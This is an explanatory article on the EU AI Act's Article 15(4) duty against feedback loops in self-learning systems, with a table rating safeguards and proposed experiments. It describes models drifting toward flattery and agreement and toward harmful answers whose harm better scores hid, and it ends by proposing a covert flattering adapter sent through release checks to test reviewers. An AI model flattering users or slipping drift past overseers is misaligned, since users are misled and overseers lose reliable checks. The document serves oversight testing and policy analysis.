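Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires safeguards against feedback loops in high-risk AI systems that keep learning after release. Developers must design these systems so that biased outputs are as unlikely as possible to affect later inputs, and must take appropriate measures against any feedback loops that remain.

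The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* gives the example of a hiring system that is biased against one group of applicants. If the system's recommendations affect who gets hired and the developer retrains it on the results, the bias can grow.

Most chatbots and code editors aren't high-risk systems under the Act, so the duty wouldn't apply to them. Article 15(4) also doesn't name the appropriate measures or set a limit on drift. It is unclear whether a model "continues to learn" if its developer retrains it in batches and releases each version separately, or whether flattery counts as a biased output. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) finds shortcomings in Article 15 more generally and treats feedback loops as one cause of distribution shift, a change in the data a system encounters.

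The duty isn't in force yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), mentions delays in preparing the technical standards meant to help developers comply.

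### How strong the evidence is

| Failure | Safeguard | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The log omits what the model avoids | Random outputs | Helped in simulated recommenders |
| The model fits the users who react most | Held-out users, one vote per person | Mostly arithmetic |
| Polite reactions become lessons | Leaving out unclear reactions | Helped in a small simulated loop, but the gains faded |
| Users approve of failed work | Verified outcomes | Best results in the same loop, but only for tasks that someone can check |
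| Small changes add up | KL penalty from a fixed model | Clear in theory, with indirect experimental support |
| Small changes add up | Reference data, restarting each round | Helped in several experiments, none with real users choosing outputs |
| The reward favours agreement | Agreement penalty | A proof and one test without retraining |
| Users reward harmful answers | General safety data | Little effect in a simulated loop, and better scores hid the harm |
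| Users reward harmful answers | Filtering by a language model | Mixed in a simulated loop, with subtler steering in one setting |
| A bad version reaches users | Test suites and A/B tests | Real successes and failures |
| A fault appears after release | Behaviour tracking and rollback | Real successes, for faults that someone noticed |

No test has compared these safeguards inside the same loop. Williams and colleagues have published their code, so researchers could start with its simulated users, which are known to corrupt a model. They could add a fixed KL reference, an agreement penalty and verified outcomes, first separately and then together. They would need to compare versions of the model that had learned equally well from honest users, because a safeguard can stop drift just by stopping all learning.

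Companies could test their release checks by training an adapter to flatter users slightly more each round, putting it through the normal release process without telling the reviewers, and counting the rounds until someone stops it. The count would show how much drift the checks let through, and the adapter would never need to reach the public.
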